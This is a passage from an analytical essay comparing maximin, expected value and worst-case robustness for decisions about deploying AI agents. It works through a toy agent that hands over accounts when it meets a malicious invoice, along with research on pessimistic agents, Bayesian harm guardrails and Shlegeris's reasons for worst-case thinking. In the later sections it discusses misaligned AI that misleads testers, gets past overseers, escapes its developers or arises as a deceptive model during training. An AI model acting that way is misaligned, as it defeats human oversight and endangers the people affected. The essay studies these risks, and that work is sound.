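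That last step isn't quite right. If we add a third option that pays $1 for sure, maximin requires you to take it, because each bet could pay nothing. But no belief about the election could justify this by expected value, since at least one of the bets is worth $50 or more on average whatever probability you give to X winning. A follower of maximin treats X's defeat as certain when judging one bet and X's victory as certain when judging the other. Harsanyi could reply that this makes the rule look even worse, while a defender of maximin could reply that it shows that ignorance is different from a strange set of probabilities.

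In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik objects, much as Harsanyi does, to the popular idea that we should assume the worst until someone disproves it. If preliminary studies suggest that one new pesticide very probably causes cancer and find no sign that another does, regulators who assume the worst about both will spend as much effort on controlling the second as the first. Tomasik would rather they made rough estimates, such as a 90% chance for the first and 40% for the second, even though the numbers are somewhat arbitrary. He still favours moving slowly on unprecedented technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology, and defends this by expected value. A delay loses little if people will have the technology for billions of years, but a mistake could do lasting harm.

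### Does maximin assume infinite risk aversion?

Other economists made a related objection to Rawls. A risk-averse person will accept a lower average result in return for a better worst case. Under maximin, people accept any reduction in the average, however large, for even the slightest improvement in the worst case. The economist Richard Musgrave called this infinite risk aversion unlikely, since people might well trade some of their guaranteed minimum for a chance of larger gains.

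Sunstein compares two options. One has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of an outcome just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second option, which seems absurd.

Sunstein nevertheless thinks the objection fails. The example is persuasive because it includes probabilities, whereas the case for maximin concerns decisions made without them. If you knew only that one option could end in great wealth or a terrible outcome, and the other in something very bad or just short of terrible, you couldn't tell how much you were giving up on average by choosing the second.

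Many economists would reply that there are always probabilities, because we can infer them from people's choices. Milton Friedman, for instance, thought we could treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal something like this, but points out that we could say the same of his two Labradors when they decide how to react to a strange noise. Inferring a probability from someone's choice doesn't show that they had any good reason to believe it. He imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one. If you agree to draw, an economist can infer that you think at least half the balls are blue, but neither of you has learned anything about the urn.

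Harsanyi shows that anyone who must choose between two bets will act as if one side were at least as likely as the other, and Sunstein shows that this implied probability may have no basis. Both could be right, but they disagree about whether it is better to act on an invented probability or to use a rule that needs none. Decision theorists haven't settled this question, and Sunstein says only that their work hasn't ruled maximin out.

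He concedes that the objection has some force when people know a range. Suppose a terrible outcome has a probability between 0.02% and 0.05%, and nobody can be more precise. An unqualified maximin rule would still require regulators to eliminate the danger at any cost. Maxmin expected utility handles this case better, because regulators would use the least favourable figure, 0.05%, and weigh the danger against the benefits as usual.

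### Triviality and rarity

Maximin looks most sensible when following it means giving up almost nothing, which leads to the complaint that a rule restricted to such cases is trivial. If people can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay the dollar. If two options have equally good best cases and one has a far better worst case, someone who knows nothing about the probabilities hardly needs a formal rule to choose between them.

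Following maximin in real policy usually means giving up a lot. Sunstein thinks it implausible that governments should care "very little, if anything" about what they would lose by following it on climate change, since energy prices would rise steeply and poverty and unemployment would probably rise too. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home indefinitely. Buchak argues more generally that if maximin applies only when the differences between the non-disastrous outcomes are small, it won't help with most policy questions, and if it applies more widely, its users will ignore differences that matter.

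Sunstein applies this to AI, arguing that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". If he is right about the gains, a ban on AI fails Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about anything above the guaranteed minimum. Supporters of a ban would have to argue either that the gains are smaller than they seem or that maximin is right even when it means giving up large gains. A narrower precaution, such as delaying a release by a month for extra tests, might still meet the condition because it would give up much less.

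Sunstein also thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is fairly rare. Regulators often have data on similar cases, and when they don't, they can usually give a probability range, such as between 1% and 5%. Sometimes they can decide with even less information. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

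But rare cases do occur, and Sunstein believes we are living with some of them. He asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a good basis for choosing, because there are no past cases to consult. AI may satisfy the condition about missing probabilities in Gardiner's principle better than almost any other technology, yet fail the condition about gains.

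### Sunstein's two questions

Since Rawls's conditions are so restrictive, Sunstein looks for a way to judge without probabilities when maximin is worth following. He asks how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by choosing maximin. Regulators can often answer both questions at least roughly, even if they have no idea how likely the outcomes are.

In his example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, and the other has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Under maximin you take the first option, because −5 is better than −6. This improves your worst case by 1 and reduces your best case by 5. That seems a poor trade if 15 is much better than 10 and you hardly care about the difference between −5 and −6, but maximin is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death.

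We can check this by asking what probabilities would justify the choice. Suppose that both options turn out well in the same circumstances, which have probability $p$. The riskier option then has the higher expected value when

$$15p-6(1-p) > 10p-5(1-p),$$

which simplifies to $p>\tfrac{1}{6}$. The safer option is better only if the chance of things going badly is more than five in six. Now suppose that the worst outcome of the riskier option includes somebody's death, and that its value on the same scale is really −500. The riskier option is then better only if $p$ is above 99%. Someone who doesn't know $p$ has a much stronger reason to play safe in the second case, and they can see this from the payoffs alone.

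In a similar example from Sunstein about regulation, allowing a new technology rather than banning it would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin, the government would ban it. Sunstein would probably allow it, because a country can absorb a $10 million loss and a ban would give up the chance at $2 billion a year. When two options have roughly equal worst cases and one has a far better best case, he recommends maximax, which compares options by their best outcomes.

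These questions matter more when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand hazards that could be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities, and up to a thousand others that are very bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. The society can eliminate any of them at a high price. Under maximin, it starts with the possible catastrophes and may run out of money before it addresses the harms that are almost certain to occur.

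He favours maximin when the probabilities are unknown, it avoids a much worse worst case, the options don't differ hugely in their potential gains, and following it doesn't cause very large losses. In other circumstances, he thinks no simple rule will do and people have to use their judgment. He also warns regulators to pay attention to best cases, since a new technology might bring extraordinary benefits. But if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, he thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures, and he gives AI as one example.

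## Where the two formulas agree and where they differ

Worst-case robustness requires a system $f$ to satisfy

$$\max_{x\in X}L(f,x)\le t,$$

and maximin tells a decision-maker to find

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{s}\,V(a,s).$$

These look more different than they are, because one uses losses and the other uses payoffs. If we treat $-V(a,s)$ as the loss from option $a$ in state $s$, maximin becomes

$$\min_{a}\,\max_{s}\,[-V(a,s)].$$

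Both formulas now take the largest loss over a set, but for robustness the set contains inputs to a system, while for maximin it contains complete states of the world. In the company's table, the attack state contains a bad input for A, the peculiar invoice. A tester who sent A this invoice would see it hand over the accounts, and that one test would show that A fails the requirement. In the social-harm state, both agents handle every request properly, so no tester could reproduce the harm by sending something to either of them.

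Defining an input as the entire history of the world after deployment would enlarge $X$, but the loss would have to change too, because $L$ measures how badly the agent behaves, and in this state it behaves well. If the loss counted everything that went wrong, whatever the cause, both agents would fail because of something neither could prevent, as when a pedestrian leaps in front of a careful driver. The company already knows that deployment can end badly, and it would learn nothing about the difference between A and B.

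The formulas also differ in how they use the largest loss. The robustness requirement compares it with a threshold. At $t=10$, agent B would pass with a score of 9 on every input, just as it passes with a score of 2. Maximin ranks the options by their largest loss, so it would rank the 2 above the 9, and it always selects an option, even if every option could end terribly. This difference is easy to remove. Developers often train a system to make its worst loss as small as possible, which is a kind of ranking. A cautious board could likewise set a threshold, such as never doing anything that could lead to a loss of more than 1,000 units, but it would then have to reject both agents.

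A robustness requirement evaluates a system, whereas a decision-maker compares options, some of which aren't systems. Deploying nothing has a payoff in every state, but it has no loss on any input because there is no system to receive the input. The company could also wait six months, or release B to ten customers and see what happens. A proof that B's loss never exceeds the threshold would give the company some information about one option in its table, deploying B.

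The last difference is whether someone is trying to bring about the worst case. If an attacker is looking for the peculiar invoice, the company has reason to expect the worst input, however rare it is in ordinary use. Only one state of the world will occur, and nobody in the example is trying to make it the social-harm state. If the company uses maximin, it singles out that state by choosing that rule.

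### When they coincide

The formulas recommend the same system if the only uncertainty is which input will arrive, the only choice is which system to use, and the aim is the smallest worst-case loss. Each state is then an input, each option is a system, and each payoff is a loss with its sign reversed:

$$\max_{f}\,\min_{x}\,[-L(f,x)] = -\min_{f}\,\max_{x}\,L(f,x).$$

Under these conditions, anyone who uses maximin picks the system with the smallest worst loss, which meets the threshold if any available system does.

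We can create nearly these conditions by deleting the social-harm column and the row for deploying nothing. Maximin then selects B, as it did when the company dismissed the social harm as far-fetched, and B also passes the robustness requirement. If we put the column back, A is ten units ahead again. The row would also matter if B didn't exist, because maximin would then select deploying nothing, while the requirement would show only that A fails.

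Even without the extra row and column, the two formulas' agreement depends on the payoffs tracking the losses. Suppose a successful attack did 5 units of damage rather than 5,000. A's payoff in the attack state would be 95, compared with B's 90, so maximin would select A. But A would still give away the accounts, and its loss on the invoice would remain 1,000. The payoffs include usefulness, which can make up for bad behaviour, but the robustness loss does not include it.

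### Opponents and nature

A company can plan for the worst case because it predicts that the worst case will happen. Suppose it is in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, against an attacker who sees which agent it has deployed and sends whatever input does the most damage. If the company deploys A, the invoice is certain to arrive, so A's expected value is −4,900, the same as its worst payoff in the attack state. B's expected value is 90. A company that maximises expected value therefore picks B, as a company using maximin would, because it has correctly predicted what the attacker will do.

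The argument is more complicated if neither side can see the other's move. Suppose the company has two other agents, C and D. C falls for a certain invoice and D for a certain email, and the attacker has time to prepare only one.

| Company's choice | Attacker prepares the invoice | Attacker prepares the email |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy C | −100 | 100 |
| Deploy D | 100 | −100 |

If the company simply picks an agent, it could end up with −100. If it tosses a coin, its expected payoff is 0 whichever attack comes. The attacker can also toss a coin, which limits the company to an expected payoff of 0 whatever it does. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two figures match in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many moves. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with which the company and the attacker choose their moves, and $u$ is the company's expected payoff,

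$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,u(p,q)=\min_{q}\,\max_{p}\,u(p,q).$$

The company's coin toss therefore maximises its expected value against an attacker who plays as well as possible, but it is not the best reply to a careless one. For example, if attackers always send the invoice, the company should deploy D every time and collect 100.

Real attacks are rarely exactly zero-sum. A thief who steals the accounts wants money, and may gain far less than the customers lose. Planning for the worst input still makes sense if the thief's preferred input is also the one that hurts the company most. But if the thief only wanted free use of the agent to write advertisements, the worst case would overstate the danger.

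Decision theorists also describe "games against nature", in which the other player is the state of the world, such as the weather when the walker decides whether to take an umbrella. These differ from games against an attacker because being vulnerable to a bad event doesn't make it more likely. Rain is no more likely when the walker leaves the umbrella at home, but an attacker is more likely to send the invoice if the company has deployed the agent that falls for it.

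In the company's table, the wider social harm belongs to a game against nature, because no opponent looks at the payoffs and chooses that column. Its probability stays at 0.5% however much the company stands to lose. Von Neumann's theorem supports preparing for the best available attack, but it doesn't justify treating the social harm as certain. Using maximin for that column requires a different argument, such as one based on Rawls's conditions.

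### From one distribution to all of them

Maxmin expected utility, which uses the lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions, covers the ground between expected value and maximin. One way of building the set makes the whole range easy to see. Start with the company's own probabilities $P$ and suppose that they deserve a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, while the remaining $\varepsilon$ could follow any distribution $Q$ at all. The worst $Q$ puts all its weight on the worst state, so the lowest expected value of option $a$ is

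$$(1-\varepsilon)\,EV(a)+\varepsilon\,\min_{s}V(a,s).$$

With a single distribution ($\varepsilon=0$) this is ordinary expected value, and with every distribution ($\varepsilon=1$) it is maximin. The company's options score as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Deploy A | Deploy B | Deploy nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 0 | B |
| 0.5% | −10 | 30 | 0 | B |
| 2% | −98 | −59 | 0 | Nothing |
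| 100% | −5,900 | −5,910 | 0 | Nothing |

The company deploys B, as an expected-value maximiser would, only while its doubts about its probabilities are slight. Once $\varepsilon$ passes about 1%, it deploys nothing, as maximin recommends. A overtakes B only when $\varepsilon$ passes 80%, and by then both are far worse than deploying nothing.

The same calculation works for inputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of an agent's inputs that hostile senders control. The agent's average loss can be as high as $1-\varepsilon$ times its ordinary average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times its worst loss. With the threshold at 10, A passes as long as hostile senders control less than about 0.9% of its inputs. B passes whatever their share, because its loss is 2 on every input.

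The two formulas have the same algebra, but $\varepsilon$ means something different in each. In the formula for inputs, it is a claim about who is writing to the agent, and the company could look for evidence in its records. In the formula for the decision, it is how much the company distrusts its own estimates. Records may help improve those estimates, but they don't determine how much distrust is reasonable.

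### A capable adversary

A sufficiently capable AI might turn the game against nature into a game against an opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky urges alignment researchers to think like security engineers, who assume that something intelligent will look for every weakness they leave. An AI that has goals that conflict with ours and plans much better than we do could act without waiting for a strange input. It could mislead its testers, play competitors off against each other, or deliberately bring about the wider social harm. The third column of the table would then be one of the opponent's moves, and the company should expect the worst state for the same reason that it should expect the worst invoice. If this is right, the distinction between the two formulas disappears for the systems that matter most.

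Much of this is convincing, and Shlegeris accepts it when something is optimising against us. He imagines ten smart people checking the actions that a misaligned AI proposes, and thinks the AI would probably find a harmful action that they wouldn't recognise as dangerous.

But the argument applies only if such an AI exists, and the company doesn't know whether it does. Let $q$ be the probability that it exists, and let $EV(a)$ be the expected value of option $a$ if it doesn't. Suppose also that the AI would always bring about the worst state in the table, which is generous to the objection. The expected value of the option is then

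$$(1-q)\,EV(a)+q\,\min_{s}V(a,s).$$

This is the earlier formula with $q$ in place of $\varepsilon$. If $q$ is 0.1%, B is worth 54 and the company should deploy it, but if $q$ is 2%, B is worth −59 and the company shouldn't. Two people who agree with Yudkowsky about what a capable misaligned AI would do could still disagree about deployment because they disagree about $q$.

A defender of the objection could fairly reply that the table's losses are far too small. If the AI would do 10 million units of damage, deploying B is a mistake once $q$ exceeds about six in a million. With stakes this high, maximizing expected value leads to the same choice as maximin for almost any $q$ that people seriously propose, because even a tiny probability of an enormous loss gives a large expected loss. But someone using expected value would have to reconsider if good evidence put $q$ at one in a billion, while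 someone using maximin would not. Both would have to reconsider if a rival were about to release the same AI anyway, because deploying nothing would no longer guarantee a payoff of zero.

Shlegeris also separates the question of whether a misaligned AI exists from the question of how it would behave. The training process isn't aimed at producing a misaligned system. It may produce one anyway if most of the systems it could find are misaligned, but if half of them were aligned, developers would have about a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. He thinks alignment researchers often confuse this situation with one in which something is optimising against them, and admits he has made this mistake himself. In the terms used here, developers play against nature when they train the system, and against an opponent only if training has produced a misaligned one.

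If nobody has a sound basis for any value of $q$, that could be a good reason to use a pessimistic rule. But this is the familiar argument from missing probabilities, and it would apply equally to a danger with no intelligence behind it.

### Agents that assume the worst

The distinction is harder to apply to a system that itself uses a pessimistic rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of such a system. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should reason when the world is too complicated for any of its models to be exactly right. The agent averages over hypotheses when it has grounds for giving them probabilities. Otherwise, it puts them in a set without weights and judges each plan by the hypothesis under which that plan does worst.

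In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, this agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. The problems were very simple, and actions had no lasting effect on the environment, so the result is weak evidence about realistic tasks. The title calls this robustness, although the agent is following a decision rule. Both descriptions are reasonable because the possible environments are states of the world for the agent making the choice and test cases for the researchers evaluating it.

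Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove much stronger results about an idealised agent. It has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get if it acts in a certain way. It gives each model a weight and updates the weights as evidence comes in. At every step it goes down the list, starting with the most probable model, until the models it has included cover more than a fixed share $\beta$ of the total weight, such as 95%. If $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ is this set and $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the expected reward of plan $\pi$ according to model $\nu$, the agent follows the plan that achieves

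$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\beta}V_\nu(\pi).$$

This is maxmin expected utility with a set that changes as the agent learns. Cohen and Hutter remark that the formula makes the agent look as though it believes in an adversary, but the agent would be just as cautious if no adversary existed.

On its own, such an agent would avoid anything new, including things worth learning. It therefore has a mentor, which could be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its pessimistic estimate is zero, the lowest possible reward.

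Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, the argument uses an altered copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, observations fit both models equally well, so the copy keeps its weight relative to the true model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays in the set, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor.

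If $w_E$ is the copy's weight at the start, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

For example, if $w_E$ is 0.001, the agent needs a $\beta$ of at least 99.999% to keep this probability below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor act for a long period could improve the starting weights.

Nobody has to define $E$ in advance or recognise it when it happens. If no customer's accounts have ever gone to a stranger, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't send them to one just because an invoice contains a peculiar line of text. This is close to what robustness requires. But the proof assumes that the true model of the world is in the agent's collection and that $E$ is simple enough for the models to detect. It rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause it, and it doesn't cover a social harm that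 results from ordinary actions the mentor takes every day. Nobody could run the agent as described, because the calculations are intractable unless its collection of models is very simple.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that pessimism is "not crippling" to the pursuit of reward. In their toy example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of a half, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. More extreme pessimism may be more harmful. They cite 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that always planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

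An agent can also be cautious without a pessimistic rule. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximises expected value almost all the time. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. Once it is getting high rewards, trying anything new can gain it little and could lose it a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$, so with $L=999$ it hands over by the time $p$ reaches 0.2%.

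Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with a large enough $L$, this agent is never the first to cause a given simple event. The $L$ their proof requires doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can detect the event. They acknowledge that no computer could run the agent exactly, that it avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and that it might build a successor without the safeguard. The agent's guarantee closely resembles that of the earlier pessimistic agent, although it uses a different rule. You couldn't tell from an agent's caution alone whether it was following maximin, a milder pessimistic rule, or expected value with pessimistic beliefs.

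### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Bengio calls current tests for bad behaviour useful but insufficient, and asks whether it is possible to prove that an AI is unlikely to take a harmful action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail, a check that blocks an agent's action if the probability of harm is too high.

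The argument starts from a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the others may outweigh the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the true probability can't be higher than the committee's figure.

Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail needs a rule for which to include. Taking them from most to least plausible, it keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

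| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 90% | 0.1% |
| Worrying | 9% | 2% |
| Alarming | 1% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.7%. With $\alpha$ at 1, the guardrail keeps only the reassuring theory and uses 0.1%. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 it also keeps the worrying theory and uses 2%, and with $\alpha$ at 0.005 it adds the alarming theory and uses 40%. If the company blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, the guardrail allows this action at the first setting and blocks it at the other two. The choice of $\alpha$ is similar to the choice of how many distributions to consider, from a single one to all of them.

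The guarantee depends on the true theory staying in the set. Bengio and colleagues show that, as evidence accumulates, the chance that the theory's probability ever drops below a fraction $\delta$ of its starting value is at most $\delta$. So if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times that starting value, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest estimate in the set is never below the true chance of harm. For example, if the true theory starts with a probability of 1% and the company accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory starts with zero probability.

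Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. An agent learns which arms pay well, but the machine explodes and ends the game if a single payout is too large. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each, a guardrail with a very low $\alpha$ rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. In this small test, using the highest estimate had no clear advantage over averaging, except for someone willing to give up most of the reward for fewer explosions. They list excessive caution among the problems they haven't solved.

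Another guardrail had access to the true probabilities but still allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns would be about 93%. A limit on the risk of each action is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that nothing bad will ever happen.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach for a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would make a specified harm too much more likely than giving no answer would. The system's estimates approximate an average over possible explanations of the data, so the guardrail doesn't rely on the most alarming plausible explanation.

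The main theorem by Bengio and his co-authors limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are extremely rare, and that training has no tendency to find them because it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. As Shlegeris says, rarity isn't reassuring if something is searching for the rare cases, so the theorem relies heavily on the claim that nothing in training is searching for them. LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and several of the co-authors work, stresses that the case rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, for instance.

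### Choosing a pessimistic agent by expected value

Suppose the company can't build B, but it can build a pessimistic agent, P, which asks a human mentor about anything unfamiliar. This makes P slower, so its usefulness is only 70, compared with 100 for A. If P resists the attack, its payoff is 70 in ordinary use, 70 in the attack state and −5,930 in the social-harm state. Its expected value is

$$0.985\times 70+0.01\times 70+0.005\times(-5930)=40,$$

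which is better than 20 for A and 0 for deploying nothing. A company that maximises expected value therefore deploys P. It uses the company's ordinary probabilities to do so, and it doesn't need to share P's pessimism. If P's caution reduced its usefulness to 45, its expected value would be 15 and the company would deploy A instead.

This argument works even if P isn't robust. Suppose one attack in ten succeeds against P, perhaps because its models leave out some danger. P's expected value falls from 40 to 35, so the company still prefers it to A, although P now fails the worst-case requirement.

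A company that uses maximin would make the opposite decision and refuse to deploy P, even though P is almost as pessimistic as the company. P's worst payoff is −5,930, because its caution doesn't remove a harm that follows from deployment itself, while deploying nothing guarantees 0.

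## Requiring robustness while judging risk by expected value

The company preferred the pessimistic agent P to A because a successful attack on A would cause such a large loss, and it reached that decision without using a pessimistic rule. It can defend requiring full robustness in the same way, since B has an expected value of 60, compared with 20 for A and 0 for deploying nothing. But the ranking of A and B depends on the 1% chance of an attack, and would reverse if that chance were small enough.

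### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the probability of the attack state. Keep the chance of the wider social harm at 0.5%, so that ordinary use has the remaining probability, $0.995-p$. The expected values are then

$$EV(A)=100(0.995-p)-4900p-0.005\times 5900=70-5000p,$$

$$EV(B)=90(0.995-p)+90p-0.005\times 5910=60.$$

B's figure doesn't change with $p$, because an attacker has nothing to find. The agents tie when $70-5000p=60$, which gives $p=0.2\%$.

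| Chance of the attack state | Deploy A | Deploy B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | A |
| 0.1% | 65 | 60 | A |
| 0.2% | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| 0.3% | 55 | 60 | B |
| 1% | 20 | 60 | B |

If there is no attacker, A beats B by 70 to 60, and a company that insisted on B would give up ten units for no benefit. If there is a 0.3% chance that someone will exploit the invoice, the company should insist on B even though it expects no attack. Its demand for robustness therefore depends on how likely an attack is.

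The break-even probability is the usefulness lost by choosing B, 10, divided by the damage an attack would do, 5,000. If an attack would do 5 million units of damage, the break-even probability would be two in a million, and the company would want a robust agent in almost any circumstances. An outsider could easily think the company was following maximin, but a company following maximin would deploy neither agent.

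The chance of social harm does not affect the break-even point, because the harm is equally likely with either agent and reduces the value of each by 6,000 units. It does affect whether the company should deploy either agent. If $s$ is the chance of social harm, B is worth $90-6000s$, which is negative once $s$ exceeds 1.5%. Someone who studies attackers could therefore tell the company which agent is better without having an opinion about whether the company should release either.

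This company's engineers can work to a worst-case specification, with no loss above 10 on any input, even though a critic might say the company has no real requirement, only a preference that currently favours B. The company adopted the specification because of its expected value, and would drop it if another option came to have a higher one.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

AI researchers often assume that something will go as badly as it can, for very different reasons. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 post by Shlegeris, lists six. Mary Phuong distinguishes believing that things will go badly from choosing to work on the cases where they do, which helps to sort the reasons.

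The company's attacker is an example of the first reason, that something is optimising against you. This is a belief about what will happen. If a critic calls some harmful action far-fetched, Shlegeris would agree that it is strange among all possible actions, but expect it anyway because a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. To change his mind, the critic would have to show that nothing is selecting for such actions, or that they don't exist or are too hard to find. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people in this position should look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible. But he is less worried than Yudkowsky about an AI that becomes superintelligent during training and escapes from an isolated computer by exploiting unknown physics. He expects a misaligned AI to wait until its developers connect it to the internet, which they will want to do anyway to make money.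 They disagree here about how AI will develop, but could both use the same decision rule.

Things may also go badly because most of the possibilities are bad, even if nobody chooses the bad ones on purpose. Shlegeris takes his example from Hubinger and colleagues, who argue that training has more paths to a deceptive system, which only appears to share its developers' aims, than to one that really shares them. This too is a belief about likelihood, so someone who finds it far-fetched should argue about what the possibilities are and how likely training is to reach each one.

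The third reason is generality, which cryptographers cite when accused of pessimism. If they can't find a method that survives constant eavesdropping, they at least learn that people must keep eavesdroppers away by some other means. In AI research, people developing certain kinds of adversarial training assume that they can't look inside the model at all. They don't believe this, but are choosing where to work, in Phuong's terms. They want a method that would still work if attempts to understand models' internals failed.

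The fourth reason, marginal impact, is also a choice of where to work. It is the argument from the S-shaped curve. If $P$ is the chance of success and $x$ is the amount of progress, the standard curve of this shape has the slope

$$\frac{dP}{dx}=P(1-P).$$

The slope is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $P$ is 1% or 99%, so the same small step forward does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at either extreme. This is purely an expected-value argument, and it has the usual weaknesses of such arguments. A commenter on the post pointed out that if everyone else is already working on the even-odds cases, you should probably work on something else.

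Shlegeris's name for the fifth reason is "Murphyjitsu". Sometimes a good outcome requires many separate things to go right. He doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and corrupt it, but he suspects that there are about a hundred dangers as plausible as that one. If each had a 1% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

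$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

At 0.1% each, it would be about 10%. (These probabilities are illustrative, and Shlegeris gives none.) So someone with this reason can believe that something will probably go wrong and still choose to work on dangers that are each unlikely.

The last reason is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their projects to go better than they do. Ryan Greenblatt suggested it to Shlegeris as a general reason for pessimism. It is a reason to change one's beliefs, and a fairly limited one, because someone correcting for optimism should raise their estimate of trouble without treating the worst outcome as certain.

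You could accept all six reasons and still choose by expected value, because none of them gives a bad outcome more weight than its probability warrants. They either change the probabilities or identify problems worth working on. One reviewer complained that the post mostly lists replies to critics without explaining the deeper differences between the reasons. That is partly fair, but Shlegeris does explain one deep difference, between an adversary and a set of mostly bad possibilities.

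### Existence and frequency

Shlegeris admits to having missed this difference, which changes which precautions help. An adversary, such as a misaligned AI trying to get past its overseers, needs only one way through, so the overseers make little progress by closing some gaps and leaving others. The risk from a training process depends instead on how common the bad models are, since a model that training never produces can't do anything.

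To see the practical difference, suppose A has ten bad inputs instead of one, and fixing each makes A one unit less useful, so that fixing all ten turns A into B. In the first version of the example, there is no attacker, and each bad input has a 0.1% chance of turning up by accident. In the second, there is a 1% chance of an attacker who will find any bad input that remains. The damage is 5,000 units in both versions.

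| Bad inputs fixed | Expected value with accidents | Expected value with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Nine | 56 | 11 |
| All ten | 60 | 60 |

With accidents, each fix prevents five units of expected damage and costs one, so nine fixes achieve most of what ten would. With an attacker, the first nine fixes cost nine units and prevent nothing, because the attacker uses the tenth input. The company would do better to make no fixes to A than to stop at nine, so a company that cares only about expected value may want a requirement that covers every input. If its attackers gave up after a few attempts, partial fixes would be worth more.

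Both kinds of reasoning apply to a developer who is worried about misaligned AI, but at different stages. Let $m$ be the probability that training produces a misaligned model that passes the tests, and let $r$ be the probability that such a model then finds a way past the safeguards. The risk is

$$m\times r.$$

Reducing $m$ from 10% to 1% makes the risk ten times smaller, even though training could still produce a bad model. But closing nine of the ten gaps in the safeguards may leave $r$ close to 1.

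Knowing what share of possible models are bad isn't enough to estimate $m$, because training is more likely to produce some models than others. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, worries that it may favour the bad ones. Developers can penalise bad behaviour, but the result may be a model that still pursues reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. A model whose main goal was wide deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in tests, so training would reinforce that goal. If Christiano is right, bad models could be rare among all possible models and still be a likely result of training, even if the training process is not an adversary.

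### Schneier's two essays

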